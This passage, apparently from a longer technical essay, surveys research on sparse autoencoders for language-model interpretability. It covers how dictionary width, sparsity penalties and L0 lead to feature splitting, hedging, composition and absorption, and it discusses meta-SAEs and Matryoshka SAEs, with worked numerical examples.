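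At the optimum, no latent is active for any datapoint within $\lambda$ of the offset. For example, a text at $(0.08, 0.06)$ is 0.1 from the offset, which here is zero. Leaving every latent inactive gives a squared error of 0.01, while exact reconstruction incurs a penalty of 0.02. By Dorrell's test, no extra latent can lower the loss of an otherwise optimised dictionary if every residual, the part of a vector that the reconstruction misses, has length at most $\lambda$.

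Dorrell tested the idea with 30 latents on artificial two-dimensional data shaped like a cross. Only four latents became active, one for each arm, because the data consisted of just those four rays. In this case, the objective finds the right number of features however many latents are available.

Activations may rarely satisfy the stopping rule, because even a small deviation from a latent's direction breaks it. When a latent points exactly at a datapoint, the penalty shrinks the activation by $\lambda$ and leaves a residual of that length. A datapoint slightly off the latent's ray has a longer residual, so another latent would lower the loss, if only by a tiny amount. Language varies in so many ways that the activations for "geometry" are unlikely to lie on one ray.

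No one trains dictionaries anywhere near the limit of one latent per datapoint, which could mean billions of latents for a training set like that of Bricken and colleagues. An ordinary SAE might not even be able to reach it. In the comments on Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find true features* (2024), a reader doubted that a single-layer encoder could keep a latent for one input direction from also responding to nearby directions. The one-latent-per-datapoint result is best read as describing what the loss increasingly favors as the dictionary grows.

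*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives evidence that widening an SAE does not always increase the number of features it finds. The paper uses small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on three artificial tasks that each depend on four input bits, so the number of meaningful features has a known bound. It varies the SAE's width from 32 to 1,024 latents. With a sparsity penalty coefficient of 0.1 or more, the number of features found levelled off as the width increased. With a coefficient of 0.01 it kept rising at every width tested, and with a coefficient of 10 the features vanished. The paper interprets the plateau as a measurement of the network's own structure. That is plausible for these networks, but a researcher without a known bound would have to decide which penalty was strong enough, and the paper notes that absolute counts change with the SAE's configuration.

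### Splitting where the answer is known

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) describes a harder test, using artificial data in which each datapoint comes from one of two Gaussian distributions with equal spread in every direction. The natural dictionary has two latents, one for the centre of each distribution. Yet an SAE with enough latents and suitable random weights had a lower combined loss than the ideal two-latent SAE. Shi and colleagues report that the larger SAE had 1,000 random latents in a 100-dimensional space.

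Two latents reproduce only the centres and leave the scatter around them as error. Suppose the penalty is 2 per unit of activation, and we add a latent that points in a direction unrelated to the centres. A datapoint that lies 2 units out in that direction adds 4 to the squared error without the latent. If the latent is active with strength 1, the squared error falls to 1 and the penalty is 2, for a total of 3. Gaussian scatter has no upper limit, so however large the penalty is, some datapoints lie far enough out for an extra latent to reduce the total. This fits the team's claim that a better random dictionary exists for every penalty strength, and that more data would not help.

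One could object that the loss is behaving as it should, since it penalizes all variation the dictionary fails to reproduce, including scatter. Two is the right number only because the people who built the data regard everything else as noise. But a language model's activations may well contain variation that later layers ignore, and an SAE's loss does not distinguish it from variation that those layers use.

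Makelov and colleagues also found a case in GPT-2 small where other evidence shows what the model uses. The model can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and Wang and colleagues had traced how. Some of its attention heads, which move information between tokens, detect which name occurs twice and where it stands, and later heads use both facts to copy the other name. The order of the two opening names, meaning whether the repeated name came first or, as here, second, is therefore a binary attribute that the model is known to use.

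Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on sentences of this kind and examined one of the heads that copy names. The SAEs spread the binary attribute over ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences with the same order of names, the sets hardly overlapped, and nobody could find a clear meaning for them. Overfitting doesn't fully explain this, because SAEs with different random starts or different training sentences found latents for the attribute that were more similar than chance would predict.

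For comparison, the team built a dictionary directly from labels for the two names and their order, and it controlled the model's answers better than the SAEs did. This case is stronger than the artificial one because the SAEs split a coarse division that the model demonstrably uses. The team does not call this a failure of the SAE, since the binary attribute may not belong to the best sparse description of the activations. If so, the best sparse description and the most useful causal description are at different levels. However, the evidence comes from one task in one small model, and the over-splitting result comes from one location in that model.

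### Optimal and trained dictionaries

Most of these arguments are about which features minimize the loss, but training doesn't always reach the minimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features occurred inside others. In theory, the best dictionary for two such features merges them. None of the 200 SAEs merged any features or recovered the full set. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their latents typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true feature, below the 0.95 Plascencia required for a match. About ten times as many latents were active as there were features in the data.

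Dorrell's own check on a real SAE looks more favourable to the theory. Among 3,700 of the more active latents of an SAE for GPT-2 small, no pair violated the rule about latents that are active only together with another. But the rule is necessary for an optimum, not sufficient, so a dictionary can obey it and still be far from optimal. Plascencia's experiment covered only 10 of 165 planned settings, and it is unclear how far its result carries over to language models. Still, the result is a good reason not to expect a particular SAE to match the theoretical optimum.

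Changing the objective gives more direct evidence of its influence. Ordinary penalties are computed separately for each input, so they don't reflect whether two latents share one concept. Jin and colleagues add a penalty computed over a whole batch of inputs. For latents with similar decoder directions, it sums the square roots of each latent's total squared activation. If a concept occurs in 100 inputs with strength 1, a single latent for it incurs a penalty of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, while two latents with 50 inputs each incur $2\sqrt{50} \approx 14.1$. The ordinary penalty would be 100 in both cases.

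Jin and colleagues report less splitting with this addition and no loss in reconstruction. If dictionaries at different levels of granularity can reconstruct the same activations equally well, then the level depends at least partly on the penalty. The coarser dictionary isn't necessarily the true one, because the new penalty also biases the result. It would also tend to merge two features that the model does keep separate, if their directions were similar and merging them barely increased reconstruction error.

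### Too few latents

Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem of mixing features together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that this happens when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features and the features are correlated. They call this hedging and trace it to the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty. Hedging gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower.

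Suppose a model has orthogonal features of strength 1 for Canada and ice hockey, and a dictionary has a single latent, active exactly on texts about Canada. Half of those texts mention hockey, as do a tenth of all other texts. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the offset that minimises the error contains 0.1 of the hockey direction, and the latent adds the Canada direction plus 0.4 of the hockey direction, which is the difference between the two frequencies. If a fifth of all texts are about Canada, the average squared error is 0.122, compared with 0.148 if the latent adds only the Canada direction and the offset is refitted. The latent would contain none of the hockey direction if hockey were equally common in both groups of texts, and a negative amount if it were rarer in texts about Canada.

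A general latent in a small dictionary, such as "mathematics", could be a coarse but correct description of algebra and geometry, but a hedged latent such as "Canada plus 0.4 hockey" describes both of its features wrongly. Its exact mixture also depends on how often the two features occur together in the training text. Chanin and colleagues think that both conditions for hedging, too few latents and correlated features, almost certainly hold for SAEs on language models. If they are right, researchers can't escape the biases of wide dictionaries by going back to narrow ones.

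### Is there a correct L0?

Mixing can also happen in a dictionary with enough latents if too few of them are allowed to be active at once. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice and compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction accuracy against sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value and that most SAEs in use have an L0 below it.

Their simplest experiment has five features at right angles in a space of 20 dimensions. Each is present in 40 percent of inputs, so two are present on average, and one of the five is positively correlated with all the others. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest activations across a batch of inputs, so L0 can be a fraction. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the five features exactly. They then started another SAE from this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from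 the solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the feature they were correlated with. When the correlations were negative, they took on a negative part of it. For the same reason, a latent for French poetry in a language model might contain a nonsensical negative component for Harry Potter.

A larger version had 50 features, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE again learned every feature. At 18 it mixed some features but kept many latents correct, while at 5 it got every latent wrong. Yet the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that the researchers built from the true features and restricted to the same L0. If they had relied on the standard plot of reconstruction accuracy against sparsity, they would have rejected the correct SAE.

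On a real model nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy, based on the fact that most latents should be unrelated to any given input. They take a batch of activation vectors, subtract the SAE's offset, and compute each vector's projection onto every decoder direction. They then sort all these values from high to low and take the one at position $n$ times the batch size. The number $n$ must be well above any plausible L0 so that this value comes from latents that should be inactive, and about half the SAE's width works well. If each latent represents a single feature, the value is close to zero. If latents mix many features, even those that should be inactive overlap with the input, and the value rises. In the 50-feature experiment, the proxy was lowest at an L0 of 11, the true value.

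The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The proxy was high at low L0 and dropped steeply until L0 reached about 200. SAEs near that point also did best on a set of more than 100 tests of predicting a labelled concept from a few latents. This is fairly strong evidence that L0 can be too low, and many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. The upper limit is less clear, because one of the Gemma curves had a long shallow stretch above 200 that contained its lowest point, and a high L0 did little harm to JumpReLU SAEs.

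Another surprising result of the 50-feature experiment was that the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs stayed close to the true value as the researchers varied the penalty's strength over a wide range. This resembles the landmark that Smith found lacking, but the data was built from perpendicular features that all sit at one level. The result shows that a landmark can appear when a correct level exists, but not whether a language model has such a level.

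### L0 and resolution

Even a perfectly chosen L0 would not determine how fine-grained the features should be. In the toy experiments, the researchers gave the SAE exactly as many latents as there were features, so the width was already right before they looked for the best L0. With a language model, the number of features is unknown, and the search is supposed to find it.

Splitting can also leave L0 unchanged. A geometry text activates one latent in a dictionary that has a mathematics latent, and one in a dictionary that has replaced it with separate latents for algebra and geometry. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained all had fewer than 300 active latents on average, at widths from 1 million to 34 million. L0 is higher if a dictionary keeps both the general latent and the specific ones, because a geometry text then activates two latents. But one can call either number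 correct only after deciding whether the general and specific concepts both count as features.

The proxy treats an overlap between an inactive latent and the input as a sign of mixing, which is reasonable if the true features are nearly at right angles. But if a model stores algebra and geometry along similar directions, a pure latent for algebra will overlap with every geometry text. A poor score could then reflect real fine structure in the model rather than mixing.

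One L0 may not suit a whole dictionary, either. In a middle layer of Gemma, raising L0 from 200 to 750 made most silent overlaps smaller but also produced a group of large ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents had become purer while others had started to mix features, so 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others. If so, any single L0 would leave some concepts at the wrong resolution.

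### What splitting is evidence of

When "mathematics" splits into "algebra" and "geometry", we can reasonably infer that the activations for the two topics point in different directions. If so, the layer contains information about the difference, though the difference may be only scatter, as in the two-cloud example. The split doesn't show that later layers respond to the difference, or that the model has no direction for mathematics in general.

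A latent that stays whole as the dictionary grows is potentially more informative than one that splits, because the loss favours splitting. If a concept keeps a single latent even when the dictionary has working latents to spare, its activations may really lie along one ray, like an arm of the cross. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* similarly predicts that wider SAEs should recover a growing set of stable features. But a latent can also stay whole because training never used the spare capacity. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had more than 20 million latents that were never active in the team's sample.

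Some people think the question matters less in practice. Another commenter on Till's post argued that splitting features too much is better than splitting them too little, because one can still trace a model's computation when some of its features are in smaller pieces. This seems right when the pieces have recognisable meanings and together make up the original feature. It is less convincing for the order of names in GPT-2 small, where a researcher looking at any one of the ten or more latents would have had no reason to connect it with the others, or with the simple attribute the model was using.

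## Whether latents in large dictionaries are combinations

A wider dictionary can split a concept into narrower ones, but it can also join two independent concepts, such as a colour and a shape, into one latent. Researchers call this composition. If many latents in large dictionaries are such combinations, they are poor candidates for the model's basic units, even if they are easy to describe.

The earlier example of a network with three colours and three shapes shows why an SAE would learn combinations. Suppose the six directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and every input has one colour and one shape, both with strength 1. The vector for a blue square is then $b + s$, the sum of the directions for "blue" and "square". The dictionary of six latents reconstructs this vector with two activations of 1, while the dictionary of nine can reconstruct it with one activation of $\sqrt{2}$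 on the direction $(b+s)/\sqrt{2}$.

| Dictionary | Width | Active latents (L0) | Total activation (L1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours and three shapes | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Nine coloured shapes | 9 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs exactly, but the one with nine latents is sparser by either measure. An ordinary encoder can activate only the right latent. If the "blue square" latent has encoder weights $\sqrt{2}(b+s)$ and an offset of $-\sqrt{2}$, its activation is $\sqrt{2}$ on a blue square and zero on a blue circle, a red square or any other coloured shape.

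Composition reduces the sparsity penalty through the same triangle inequality that favours splitting, but it makes features harder for researchers to find than splitting does. When "mathematics" splits into "algebra" and "geometry", each new latent is still only about mathematics. After composition, no latent represents blue alone, so a researcher studying how the network responds to blue has to notice that three different latents all include it.

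Representing $m$ independent properties with $n$ values each takes $mn$ latents if each value has its own latent, and $n^m$ if each combination does. The total activation is $m$ with separate latents and $\sqrt{m}$ with combinations. For four properties with ten values each, that is 40 latents against 10,000, and a total activation of 4 against 2. Because combinations reduce total activation but need a wider dictionary, they should become more common as dictionaries widen, probably starting with those that occur most often.

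Till's 2024 post on whether SAEs find true features made an early version of this argument and raised a further worry, that common combinations might crowd out rare features. Suppose the six-latent dictionary has room for one more latent, and the penalty is 0.1 per unit of activation. A latent for blue squares lowers the penalty on each blue square from 0.2 to 0.141, which reduces the loss by 0.059. A latent for a missing feature of strength 1 removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1, which reduces the loss by 0.9 each time the feature occurs. If blue squares are more than about 15 times as common as the missing feature, adding the blue-square latent reduces the total loss more, even though the researcher learns nothing new from it.

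### Toy models with known features

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the argument on data with two sets of two features, where every input contained one feature from each set. They trained a tiny network to pass the four features through two dimensions. The network stored each set along one axis, with the two features pointing in opposite directions. They then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional activations.

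In their first experiment, the two features in an input always had the same strength. The SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions, each representing a pair of features. Of five SAEs trained with the same settings, only one found any of the original features, and changing the learning rate or the sparsity penalty did not fix this. But a commenter pointed out that with equal strengths, all the activations lie on the diagonals, so the diagonals are the natural directions for this data. Anders agreed that the true features of the data were not the intended ones.

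The second experiment avoids that objection by letting the two strengths vary independently, and the SAEs found the diagonals even more cleanly. The penalty can explain this too. If the strengths are $a$ and $b$, latents along the original directions have a total activation of $a + b$. Latents along the diagonals reconstruct the same point with activations of $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $|a-b|/\sqrt{2}$, which add up to $\sqrt{2}$ times the larger strength. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total averages 1 for the original directions and 0.94 for the diagonals, about 6 percent less, although both dictionaries usually have two active latents.

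Another commenter thought the SAEs had succeeded. The SAEs were given only points in a plane, and the same points could have been generated from the diagonals, so the data gave no reason to treat the original directions as the real ones. The four diagonals also preserve all the information. Anders replied that a mixture in a language model might be harder to undo. If a dictionary has latents for "the" in several contexts, it is not obvious how to recover the model's feature for "the", assuming it has one.

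In a third experiment, three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, so they lay exactly along the original directions and made those directions easier to learn. The SAEs found the original features more often, but still not reliably. Because the inputs favored the original features, this is the best of the three pieces of evidence for composition.

Two sets of two features are an unusual case, however, because there are four features and four possible pairs, so a dictionary of pairs needs no extra latents. With ten features in each set, there would be 20 features and 100 pairs, and each pair would be much rarer. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the original features in larger problems of this kind, except perhaps where two features nearly always occurred together.

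### Adding latents from a wider dictionary

Nobody has a list of a language model's original features to compare with the latents, so Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different widths with each other. They trained eight SAEs on activations from one layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304. They also used two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

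SAE stitching adds latents from a wider dictionary to a narrower one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information that the narrower dictionary lacked and is called a novel latent. If adding it raises the error, the enlarged dictionary then represents the same information twice. Such a latent is called a reconstruction latent, and it can replace similar latents in the narrower dictionary.

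Testing every combination of latents would take far too much computation, so the team instead compared each decoder direction in the wider dictionary with its closest match in the narrower one. They classed a latent as novel if the cosine similarity was below 0.7 for GPT-2 small or 0.4 for Gemma. One novel latent in the 1,536-latent dictionary responds to "make sure", and its closest matches in the 768-latent dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, squared error is higher than on other inputs by 0.59 for the narrower SAE and 0.29 for the wider one.

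Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 (43 percent) had no close match in the dictionary of 768. Adding them to the smaller dictionary lowered its error by almost 10 percent, roughly half the difference between the two SAEs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in general, about a third of latents are novel when the width doubles. If so, a dictionary that grows from 3,000 to 6,000 latents has about 2,000 novel ones and uses the other 4,000 to cover what 3,000 covered before. Most of the added capacity then represents new information, and the rest represents old information more sparsely.

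Adding novel latents raises L0, because more latents are available to be active. The team next replaced groups of latents in the narrower dictionary with their close matches from the wider one, which almost always lowered L0. The effect on error is less clear, because the main text reports an improvement on average, while an appendix reports that swaps generally made the error worse. Both could be true if a few swaps reduced the error a lot. The team alternated the two steps to move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288.

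These results bear on completeness and atomicity, two of the three properties of canonical units. There is fairly strong evidence that the narrower dictionaries are incomplete. When the team compared SAEs of the same width, 94 percent of latents had a match above 0.7, so differences between training runs explain only a small part of the 43 percent. The error also fell across the whole range of widths, from 2.72 to 1.14, and the last doubling lowered it from 1.21 to 1.14. None of the first seven dictionaries captured everything that the next one did.

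But some novel latents may capture variation that the model does not use, like the random scatter in the two-cloud example. "Make sure" is a recognisable phrase, so it is probably not scatter, but the measurement alone cannot rule out scatter for the other novel latents. The experiments also don't rule out that a much wider dictionary could be complete, and the team notes that it did not study very large SAEs.

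The evidence on atomicity comes from reconstruction latents that resemble several latents in the smaller dictionary. Ordinary splitting would give each specific latent one broad parent, while a combination such as "blue square" should have two. A few latents do have several parents, so composition can happen, but the similarity cutoff makes it hard to judge how often.

In the coloured-shape example, the direction for "blue square" has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$ with both "blue" and "square", just above the cutoff of 0.7. If the direction contained twice as much blue as square, the similarities would be 0.89 and 0.45, and the latent would appear to have one parent, like a latent produced by splitting. A combination of three equal parts, such as "large blue square", has a similarity of only 0.58 with each part, so it would count as novel under the cutoff. But adding it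 to a dictionary that already had all three parts would raise the error, which the team itself treats as a sign that a latent is not novel.

The cutoff is a rule of thumb. The closest-match similarities include a cluster of high values and a long tail of lower ones, and the team chose 0.7 after looking at which latents tended to help or hurt reconstruction. Gemma needed a different cutoff, which suggests that neither value marks a natural boundary. Both cutoffs predict the effect of adding a latent fairly well on average, but the number of latents counted as novel depends on the cutoff chosen.

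### Breaking latents into meta-latents

Leask and colleagues also tried to take the latents of a wide dictionary apart. They used the decoder directions of one SAE as the training data for a second, smaller SAE, which they call a meta-SAE. It approximates each decoder direction $d_i$ as

$$d_i \approx c + \sum_j m_{ij}\, e_j$$

where $c$ is a learned offset, each $e_j$ is the direction of a meta-latent, and $m_{ij}$ is the amount of that meta-latent in latent $i$. For the nine coloured shapes, a meta-SAE with six meta-latents could recover the three colours and three shapes, with two meta-latents active on each direction.

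The team applied this to the GPT-2 small dictionary with 49,152 latents, using 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active on each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports activities, sports leagues, words starting with R, references to Ireland, and activities and actions. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

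Many of these parts make sense, but they relate to the concept in different ways. Android is an operating system, but Californian cities are not a component of the concept, and may appear because texts about Android often mention technology companies in California. A meta-latent can therefore reflect either a simpler concept that the latent contains or an association in the text.

In a more systematic check of the decompositions, the language model GPT-4o-mini received descriptions of the meta-latents active on a latent and had to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent for guessing, so the meta-latent descriptions clearly carry information about the latent. But the four wrong options described random latents, and a meta-latent labelled "sports activities" may be enough to pick out rugby from those. A harder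 test would use similar latents as the wrong options, such as cricket and hockey when the answer is rugby.

The meta-latents' directions were also similar to those of latents in an ordinary SAE of comparable size (3,072 latents). Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from ordinary SAEs and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE's reconstructions only slightly worse. This is better evidence for composition than the descriptions, because it connects the meta-latents to units that SAEs find directly in the model's activations. It suggests that many latents in a wide dictionary are approximately sums of latents from a narrow one.

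The meta-SAE explains 55.47 percent of the variance in the decoder directions and leaves nearly half unexplained. The explained share is far more than chance would produce, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5 percent of a random vector in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Yet if 55 percent is typical of a single latent with a direction of length 1, the explained part has a length of about 0.74 and the unexplained part is almost as long, at about 0.67.

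The decomposition of "Einstein" is also incomplete. Paul Ehrlich, who developed an early treatment for syphilis, was a famous German scientist whose name begins with E, so he fits four of the six meta-latents. A model must distinguish the two men to continue "Einstein's theory of" with "relativity", and the other two meta-latents, for space and electricity, seem too broad for that. The information specific to Einstein may lie in the part of the direction that the meta-SAE leaves out.

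### Is "Einstein" one unit or several?

Two arrangements inside the model could produce the same decoder direction. The model might activate separate features for "German", "scientist" and "famous" whenever it reads Einstein's name, and the SAE might combine them into one latent because they always occur together in that context. Alternatively, the latent might correspond to a single feature for Einstein, whose direction resembles those of the features for other Germans and other scientists. This resemblance could be useful because later layers could then process similar people in similar ways.

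A meta-SAE can't distinguish between these accounts, because it is trained only on the decoder directions. Suppose a model has 50 atomic features for different scientists, and each pair of directions has a cosine similarity of 0.55. A single meta-latent along their average direction would explain about 55 percent of each, and someone would probably label it "scientists". The features would then seem to decompose, even though we assumed that the model has no simpler units for them. Bricken and colleagues expected true features to form clusters of similar directions, so even a dictionary that had recovered exactly those features might fail this test of atomicity.

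The coloured shapes are a clearer case because colour and shape vary independently. One can compare a blue square with a blue circle and a red square, and check whether later layers respond to each change in the same way across all the combinations. The Einstein latent can't be tested this way with ordinary texts, because none describe an Einstein who was neither a scientist nor famous. Being a scientist and being famous vary independently across other people, but for this latent they always occur together.

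A researcher could help show whether a latent for Einstein is a combination by removing the "German" part from the model's activations on his name, then checking whether the model stops associating him with Germany but still connects him with relativity. The descriptions and reconstruction scores for meta-latents cannot provide this causal evidence.

Members of the team tried informal edits on three cities. Replacing GPT-2 small's latent for Tokyo with its latent for Paris changed the country, language, continent and currency together. Changing only some of the meta-latents made French and the euro the favoured answers for Tokyo while keeping it in Japan and Asia, though some of the margins were small. This suggests that some parts of a latent have separate effects. But not every combination of attributes was possible. One successful edit also moved Tokyo to France using a meta-latent for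 the ending "-us", which the team could not satisfactorily explain.

Even if the edits succeeded, "Einstein" could still be a single unit. The model might use the whole direction to recall facts particular to him and parts of it to choose a language or a profession. Removing the "German" part would then have its predicted effect, and so would removing the whole latent. The latent would not be atomic in the strict sense, but later layers would still respond to it as a unit.

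The parts a meta-SAE finds also depend on its size and on how many meta-latents can be active at once. With 49,152 meta-latents, it could copy every decoder direction and use one meta-latent for each, so every latent would look atomic. With only 100, it would have to use much broader parts. "Einstein" would have a single part if only one meta-latent could be active, and a limit of ten might reveal several more. Leask and colleagues got their list of Einstein's parts using 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of four active.

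The meta-SAE's training data adds another bias. Each decoder direction counts once, however often its latent is active. If the first SAE has split one concept into 200 latents, that concept supplies 200 training examples and is likely to receive a meta-latent, while a concept left whole supplies only one example. The meta-latents therefore depend partly on how the first SAE divided concepts, so they reflect some of the arbitrariness that the method was meant to expose.

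Decomposing latents with a meta-SAE is not guaranteed to stop at the right level. A meta-SAE limits how many meta-latents can be active, so its training, like that of the first SAE, favors merging parts that often occur together. "German scientist" could become one meta-latent if enough latents in the first dictionary contained both parts. Another SAE trained on the meta-latents might split it, but that SAE's width and sparsity would also affect the result.

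### Dictionaries that resist decomposition

If composition comes from the training objective, a different objective might prevent it. Till proposed a penalty on overlap between decoder directions, but it did not prevent composition when Anders and colleagues tried it in their toy model. The four diagonals are as far apart as the four original directions, so the penalty doesn't favor either set. In some runs, the penalty left two latents with the same direction, because moving one to a more useful position would have temporarily increased the total overlap.

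Bussmann and colleagues use a different constraint in their Matryoshka SAEs. They order the latents and require the first group to reconstruct the activations as well as it can without the rest. A first group of six latents has room for three colours and three shapes, but not for their nine combinations. On Gemma 2 2B, the decoder directions of these SAEs were less similar to one another than those of ordinary SAEs with the same L0 of 40, but the Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately.

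Bussmann and colleagues interpret the lower similarity as a sign of less composition. This inference works for the coloured shapes, where "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, while "blue" and "square" have a similarity of zero. It is less reliable for a language model, because genuine features may also have similar directions, as in the example of the 50 scientists.

A more direct approach penalises latents for being easy to decompose. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains an SAE and a meta-SAE together. The meta-SAE learns to reconstruct the main SAE's decoder directions, and the main SAE pays a penalty for every direction $d_i$ that the meta-SAE reconstructs well:

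$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction and $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. A perfectly reconstructed direction has a penalty of 1. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a squared error of 0.45 reduces the penalty to 0.64. Training alternates between the two SAEs, so the main SAE's directions keep moving away from those the meta-SAE has learned to reconstruct.

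Levinson used 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents for a layer of GPT-2 large. At the best setting, the average strength of the correlation between when two latents were active was 7.5 percent lower than in an ordinary SAE. Levinson also tested how well a language model could use descriptions of the latents to tell real examples from altered ones. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But reconstruction error increased by 9.3 percent, and substituting the reconstructions into the model raised its prediction loss by 3.1 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the ordinary SAE.

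These gains are small, and only 51.6 percent of matched latents had a higher description score than their counterparts. The benefit also didn't grow steadily with the penalty. At the strongest setting, latents were more correlated than in the ordinary SAE, and the error increased by 13 to 20 percent. On the larger model Gemma 2 9B, description scores improved by 8.6 percent at the setting that had worked best on GPT-2 large, but the effects on correlation were small and mixed, and Levinson had not trained the SAEs to convergence.

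The individual examples are harder to interpret as evidence about composition. An ordinary SAE for Gemma had one latent for "cookies", covering both the food and the files websites store in a browser, and the new training gave each meaning its own latent. In GPT-2 large, a latent for "too" split into one for excess, as in "too hot", and one for addition, as in "me too". These original latents covered either of two meanings, whereas "blue square" and "Einstein" involve several properties present at once.

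Separating the meanings of "cookies" makes the dictionary finer, while splitting "blue square" into its parts would mean recovering broader latents for "blue" and "square". Levinson's examples all separate meanings, as with "cookies", and the new latents were not always easier to describe. The latent for "too" scored 0.727 before it was split, and the two new latents scored 0.681 and 0.174.

Levinson accepts that "Einstein" may still deserve its own latent, even if an SAE can decompose its direction. The aim is to stop latents from mixing things in ways that cause problems, for example when strengthening a latent to change a model's behaviour also affects an unrelated topic. Levinson suspects that the strongest penalties did badly because they pushed directions apart even where the overlap reflected real structure in the data. If a model gives German scientists similar directions because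 it treats them alike, removing that similarity would make the dictionary describe the model less accurately.

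## General and specific concepts in one dictionary

"Blue" and "square" can each occur without the other, but every labrador is a dog. A network could have one direction for dogs in general and another for whatever distinguishes labradors. Researchers would then not need to choose between the coarse and fine levels, because the model would use both. An ordinary SAE is badly suited to testing this, because its training loss discourages dictionaries in which a general latent and a specific latent are active together. A common result is absorption, in which the general latent doesn't activate on the cases that a specific latent covers.

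### How absorption lowers the loss

Suppose a layer has two perpendicular directions of length 1, $p$ for dogs (the parent concept) and $c$ for what distinguishes labradors from other dogs (the child). In the 1 percent of texts with a labrador, the activation vector is $p + c$. In the 9 percent with some other dog, it is $p$. A dictionary with decoder directions $p$ and $c$ reconstructs both vectors exactly. Its activations sum to 1 for other dogs and 2 for labradors, an average of $0.09 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 2 = 0.11$ per text.

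We can now add the parent's direction to the labrador latent, so that its decoder vector is $p + c$, and adjust the encoder so that the dog latent is inactive on labradors. The labrador latent alone now supplies what both latents supplied before, so the reconstruction is still exact. The average activation falls to $0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10$.

In *A is for Absorption*, which gave the phenomenon its name, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues prove that every step between these two dictionaries also helps. Let $\delta$ be the share of the parent's direction that has moved, from 0 to 1. The dog latent's encoder weights are $p - \delta c$, and the labrador latent's decoder vector is $c + \delta p$. On a labrador text the two activations are $1 - \delta$ and 1, so the reconstruction is

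$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

for any $\delta$, while the average activation is $0.09 + 0.01(2 - \delta)$. Training can therefore slide from no absorption to full absorption without ever making the reconstruction worse.

The proof allows the vector $c + \delta p$ to become longer than 1, which standard SAEs forbid. At full absorption its length is $\sqrt{2}$, so a decoder direction of length 1 needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ to do the same work. This makes the saving smaller but does not remove it:

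| Dictionary | Activation on other dogs | Activation on labradors | Average per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 1 | 2 | 0.110 |
| Full absorption, vectors of any length | 1 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Full absorption, vectors of length 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.104 |

The saving also shrinks if the directions for "dog" and "labrador" are similar, but it reaches zero only when they are identical.

The team confirmed the effect in a very favourable setting. They trained an SAE with four latents on data with four perpendicular features, one present in 25 percent of inputs and the others in 5 percent each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The team then made one of the rare features occur only together with the common one and changed nothing else. The latent for the common feature stopped responding whenever that rare feature was present, while the SAE still recovered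 the two unrelated features perfectly.

Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied across inputs, its latent usually stayed weakly active alongside the child, at about 0.22 instead of the 1 it would have reached alone. It was inactive if the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. In another test, the child occurred without its parent 5 percent of the time, and the parent's latent activated at 0.67 when both were present. So a hierarchy can distort the dictionary even if it isn't strict. A BatchTopK SAE also showed absorption, for the same reason that TopK SAEs favour splitting.

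### The rule for optimal pairs

Dorrell's rule that no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only while another is active follows from a condition on angles. For the dog and labrador latents, let $z_{\text{dog}}$ and $z_{\text{lab}}$ be their activations, $\mu$ the average of $z_{\text{lab}}$ over all texts, and $\theta$ the angle between their decoder directions. If the dictionary is optimal, then

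$$-\cos\theta \in \operatorname{conv}\left\{\frac{z_{\text{lab}} - \mu}{\mu} \;:\; z_{\text{dog}} = 0\right\}$$

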